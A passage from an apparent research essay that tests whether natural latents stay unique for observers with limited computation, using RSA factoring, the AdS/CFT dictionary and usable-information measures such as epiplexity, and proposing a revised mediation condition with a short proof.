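These better guarantees do not make factoring any faster in practice. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes a security executive who points out that Cogentic's proof covers the number field sieve, a method already in use. An engineer at Anthropic factored a 270-digit number in September, which Newsroom America attributes to coordinated computing power, but the 2,048-bit product has 617 digits. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Rumours of a polynomial-time method circulated in late November, but the computer scientist whose remarks had started them rejected them, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).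 If somebody finds such a method, the example will need another function that is hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist.

### A translator built from the two models

The theorem's premises are enough to build a translator. Suppose Bob's latent has the value $\lambda$ and he wants to know the value of Alice's. He samples an imaginary reading of $X_1$ from his own model's $P(X_1 \mid \lambda)$ and gives it to Alice. She works out her latent from it as she would from a real reading, so neither of them needs to understand the other's latent.

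In the exact case, the answer is always right. By the mediator theorem, Alice's latent $f_1(X_1)$ has only one possible value once $\lambda$ is fixed, so every reading Bob could generate leads Alice to the same value.

In the approximate case, suppose Alice's latent $\Lambda'$ is still a function of $X_1$, but Bob's latent $\Lambda$ leaves some uncertainty about it. Given $\lambda$, the true value and the translated value are two independent draws from the same distribution. They differ with probability

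$$\sum_v P(v \mid \lambda)\,\big(1 - P(v \mid \lambda)\big) \;\le\; \sum_v P(v \mid \lambda)\,\ln\frac{1}{P(v \mid \lambda)}$$

because $1 - x$ is never more than $\ln(1/x)$. The right-hand side is the entropy of Alice's latent given $\lambda$, measured with natural logarithms. Averaging over $\lambda$ and converting to bits gives

$$P(\text{wrong translation}) \;\le\; \ln 2 \times H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$$

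In the previous section's example of a coin with unknown bias, Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Bob knows the bias, so he simulates 1,000 flips and Alice counts them. With the two redundancy errors counted separately, the bound on Bob's remaining uncertainty was 0.058 bits, so the translation is wrong at most 4.0 percent of the time. The actual error rate is about 1.8 percent. If Bob simulated many batches and took the most common answer, the rate would fall to about 1.3 percent, the lowest possible for anyone who knows only the bias.

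To translate Bob's latent into Alice's, Bob generates data from his latent and Alice works out hers from that data. So translation can take a lot of computation only if at least one of those steps does.

### Is the costly translation a problem for the theorem?

One could object that it is empty to call $N$ and its factors one abstraction when nobody can get from $N$ to the factors. The translator shows where the difficulty comes from. The table also includes a variation in which the displays print the two primes instead of their product:

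| Displays print | Translation | Sampling a display | Reading the other latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Factors to $N$ | Multiply | Copy |
| $N$ | $N$ to factors | Copy | Factor |
| $p$ and $q$ | Factors to $N$ | Copy | Multiply |
| $p$ and $q$ | $N$ to factors | Factor | Copy |

When the displays print $N$, Bob can describe how the machine produced the number, but he cannot work out his own latent, the primes it used this time, from anything he observes. When the displays print the primes, Alice can easily compute $N$ from them, but she cannot use $N$ to predict what a display will show. In both versions, the hard translation involves a latent that its owner already finds hard to use. If Alice and Bob can both generate data from their latents and recognise their latents in data, they can also translate between them with little computation.

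This answers much of the objection, though the translator needs both agents to take part. Suppose the machine picks a random message and both displays print it in code. Alice's latent is the coded text. Bob has the key, and his latent is the message. Each can read their own latent quickly, so the translator works in both directions. But Bob has to run his decoding program to translate Alice's latent into his. Alice cannot do that translation without him, even though her latent determines his.

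Translation can also be easy to compute when sampling or reading is hard. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the pair of primes, but she lists the smaller one first and he lists the larger one first. They can translate by swapping the two numbers, even though neither could find the primes from a display that prints $N$.

### The dictionary of the AdS/CFT correspondence

Computer scientists have argued that the dictionary for the AdS/CFT correspondence is hard to compute. The correspondence relates a theory of gravity, called the bulk, to a field theory, called the boundary. The dictionary matches states and operations in the bulk with those on the boundary.

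*Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) starts from a puzzle about black holes. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain two regions of space joined by a wormhole whose volume keeps growing for an extremely long time. Everything that can be measured locally on the boundary settles down quickly, so the puzzle is what on the boundary corresponds to the growing volume. Susskind had proposed that it is the complexity of the boundary state, meaning the smallest number of elementary operations needed to prepare that state from a simple starting point.

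Bouland and colleagues argue that no quantum computer could estimate this complexity efficiently. They imagine letting the boundary state evolve and disturbing it now and then with a small random operation on one quantum bit, which they call a shock. Without shocks, someone could run the evolution backwards and see how long it takes to reach the starting state, but with them, they would also have to undo each shock at the right moment. Each shock is one of four operations (one of which does nothing), so 100 shocks allow $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, patterns. Bouland and colleagues conjecture that any quantum algorithm would need time at least exponential in the number of shocks to distinguish such states from completely random ones.

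If one group of these states has short wormholes, another has long ones, and both groups look random, nobody on the boundary can tell them apart efficiently. In the bulk, however, it should be easy to tell a short wormhole from a long one. No single observer inside could measure the volume, but a simulation could include a chain of observers who signal to their neighbours before they hit the singularity, and their reports could then be combined. If the dictionary could be computed efficiently and a quantum computer could simulate the bulk efficiently, one could translate an unknown boundary state into the bulk, simulate the observers and read off the volume. This would tell the two groups apart efficiently, which the conjecture rules out.

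Bouland and colleagues conclude that either the dictionary is exponentially complex or the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis fails for quantum gravity. According to this thesis, a quantum computer can efficiently do any calculation that a physical system can do efficiently. If the thesis is true, the computationally hard step is finding the geometry behind a black hole's horizon from an unknown boundary state.

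Like the factoring example, Bouland and colleagues' conclusion rests on an unproven hardness assumption. They prove a lower bound for a simplified classical model and sketch a proof for a quantum model in which an algorithm can run the black hole's evolution forwards and backwards but cannot examine how it works. A physicist who knows the laws of the boundary theory could also measure energies, and each shock leaves a trace in the energy. Bouland and colleagues argue that using those traces would take far more copies of the state than measuring the volume in the bulk, but leave a rigorous treatment for later.

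The wormhole resembles the displays that print $N$. Suppose two laboratories each measure many copies of one boundary state, and that someone with unlimited computing time could identify the state from either laboratory's records. The wormhole's length, short or long, then nearly satisfies the redundancy condition, so any latent that makes the two sets of records independent must nearly determine it. Anyone who knows the pattern of shocks can prepare such a state quickly, so sampling takes little computation. But if the conjecture is right, neither laboratory could work out the length from its records in a feasible time.

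### Later work on the dictionary

Susskind accepted that the dictionary is highly complex, but noted that an observer who jumps into the black hole can quickly learn whether the complexity is growing at the normal rate, which should take a quantum computer exponential time to determine. He concluded that the Church–Turing thesis is false as usually stated, but holds if it covers only systems that can still communicate with the boundary. The observer inside learns the answer but cannot efficiently send it out. In the terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, she has an observable that physicists on the boundary do not share.

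*Cryptographic tests of the python's lunch conjecture* (2024) describes a proposal for telling from the shape of space which parts of the dictionary are hard to compute. Under this proposal, if space narrows, bulges and narrows again, like a python that has swallowed its lunch, operations inside the bulge are very hard to translate to the boundary. In a simplified model, the computation required doubles with every two quantum bits that the narrowing removes. *A World without Pythons would be so Simple* (Engelhardt, Penington and Shahbazi-Moghaddam, 2021) shows that operations outside any such bulge have a simple translation, at least when quantum effects on the geometry are negligible.

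These results assume that the physicist already knows the geometry. In *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary*, Akers, Bouland and colleagues (2024) distinguish translating an operation in a known geometry from discovering an unknown geometry. They compare the situation to homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on data without being able to read them. Similarly, one might be able to carry out a bulk operation through the boundary without learning what the bulk looks like.

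Akers and colleagues construct two groups of boundary states for any two geometries, for example one with a black hole and one without. Each group has roughly the pattern of quantum entanglement that its geometry requires. If some functions are too hard for quantum computers to reverse, no efficient quantum algorithm can tell the groups apart, even with many copies of a state. So discovering the geometry may be hard even without a horizon or a bulge. But the states come from simplified models of gravity built from networks, and may lack other properties that real boundary states have.

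*Learning with errors may remain hard against quantum holographic attacks* (2025) extends the point to a single number, the curvature radius of empty anti-de Sitter space. A physicist who knows that the boundary theory is in its lowest-energy state can infer that the bulk is empty anti-de Sitter space. But the paper argues that anyone who accepts the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis should not expect to get the radius from the dictionary alone.

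### Information for observers with limited time

Conditional entropy cannot register any of these costs, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction models the observer can use, and $f[x](y)$ is the probability that model $f$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. This usable entropy is the average number of bits the best available model still needs to specify $Y$. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible model, it equals ordinary conditional entropy. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is how much conditioning on $X$ lowers the usable entropy of $Y$.

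Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. The encrypted text and the plain text contain the same Shannon information about the message's topic, but a language model can predict the topic only from the plain text. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, which violates the standard rule that processing data can never add information about anything else.

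In the factoring example, the usable entropy of $N$ given the factors is zero. If the usable entropy of the factors given $N$ were only 10 bits, the model's guesses would be correct at least once in 1,024 tries on average, and Bob could check each guess by multiplying. So if factoring is hard, the usable entropy must be far more than 10 bits. This argument works only if the models have to generate answers. A model that only had to score proposed answers could multiply the two proposed factors and give probability 1 to a pair whose product is $N$ and 0 to all others, which would leave no usable entropy.

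Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, avoid this loophole by requiring that a model can both generate and score data within a time limit $T$. They choose the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. For the chosen program, they call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. Suppose a secure generator stretches a random 100-bit seed into a million bits. The output has only 100 bits of Shannon entropy, but an observer with limited time sees nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

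Epiplexity alone cannot replace entropy in the definition of a natural latent, because a very short program can describe pure noise by giving every outcome the same probability. If the redundancy condition required only low epiplexity, Bob's random zero of potential would satisfy it, even though neither meter reveals the zero.

Usable entropy is a better candidate. Xu and colleagues prove that restricting the set of models can never lower it. So if a quantity has 3 bits of ordinary entropy given a meter reading, as Bob's pair of potentials does, it has at least 3 bits of usable entropy. The pair of prime factors also fails the stricter condition when the displays print $N$, but $N$ itself still satisfies it.

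### Does the uniqueness proof survive?

The exact proof uses only probabilities, so it still shows that a translation exists. The error bound, however, relies on entropy. Restating the bound to account for limits on computation requires a measure of how much usable information one observable adds about another once the latent is known. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a measure.

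Some steps in the derivation of the bound carry over. The leftover uncertainty still splits into a part that $X_1$ removes and a part that it does not, by the definition of conditional usable information. Xu and colleagues also require that a model can always ignore an input, so extra data cannot increase usable entropy. Under Finzi and colleagues' measures, extra data can increase either epiplexity or time-bounded entropy by changing the balance between them, but it cannot increase their sum by more than a small constant.

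The derivation fails at the next step, where we put $X_2$ next to Alice's latent:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2)$$

This relies on the chain rule, by which the information in two variables is the information in one plus what the other adds, in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy breaks this rule if certain functions are hard to reverse. For example, predicting two primes and then their product is easier than predicting the product and then the primes. They also found that language models shown the final position of a chess game before its moves had more trouble predicting the data than models shown the moves first, but learned more structure. Wentworth and Lorell's proof with diagrams also uses a chain rule to split the error of a diagram into one term for each variable, so that proof would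 need replacing as well.

The bound itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose $s$ is a random string of 1,000 bits, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two unrelated one-to-one functions that scramble such strings. Both are easy to compute, but the only way to invert them is to try inputs. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the strings for which $h_1(X_1) = s$ and $h_2(X_2) = s$. Alice can compute $s$ from either observable, so $s$ satisfies the redundancy condition. But predicting $X_2$ from $X_1$ requires inverting $h_2$. Someone with time for $2^{60}$ attempts gains at most about 60 bits of usable information out of 1,000.

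Bob could therefore use a constant as his latent, with a mediation error of about 60 bits and no redundancy error. Alice's $s$ does equally well. The usual bound would limit the uncertainty about her latent given his to about 60 bits, but it is actually 1,000 bits. Longer strings can widen this gap without limit and without increasing the errors. Both latents are nearly natural for an observer with limited time, so nearly natural latents are not unique for that observer.

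We can fix this by changing the definition of mediation to require that no efficient test can distinguish real pairs of observables from pairs in which Bob uses his latent to generate each observable separately. Bob's constant fails this requirement. He cannot predict $X_2$ from $X_1$, but if he has both, he can compute $h_1(X_1)$ and $h_2(X_2)$ and check whether they match. They match for real pairs but would almost never match for separately generated ones.

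This definition allows a short proof. Suppose that, for every efficient test, the pass rates on real pairs and separately generated pairs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that Alice can efficiently compute her latent from either observable, using the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Checking whether $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ is then an efficient test. Real pairs always pass it, so separately generated pairs pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The sampling translator computes $f_1(X_1)$ from a fresh $X_1$, and the true value is $f_2(X_2)$, so it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It is also efficient if Bob can generate $X_1$ efficiently. If Bob's latent meets the same conditions as Alice's, they can translate efficiently in both directions.

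Each condition this proof adds excludes one of the difficult cases. When the displays print $N$, Bob's prime factors fail because he cannot compute them from a display. When the displays print the primes, Alice's $N$ fails because she cannot generate a display from it. If Bouland and colleagues are right, a wormhole's volume fails because nobody can compute it efficiently from boundary measurements.
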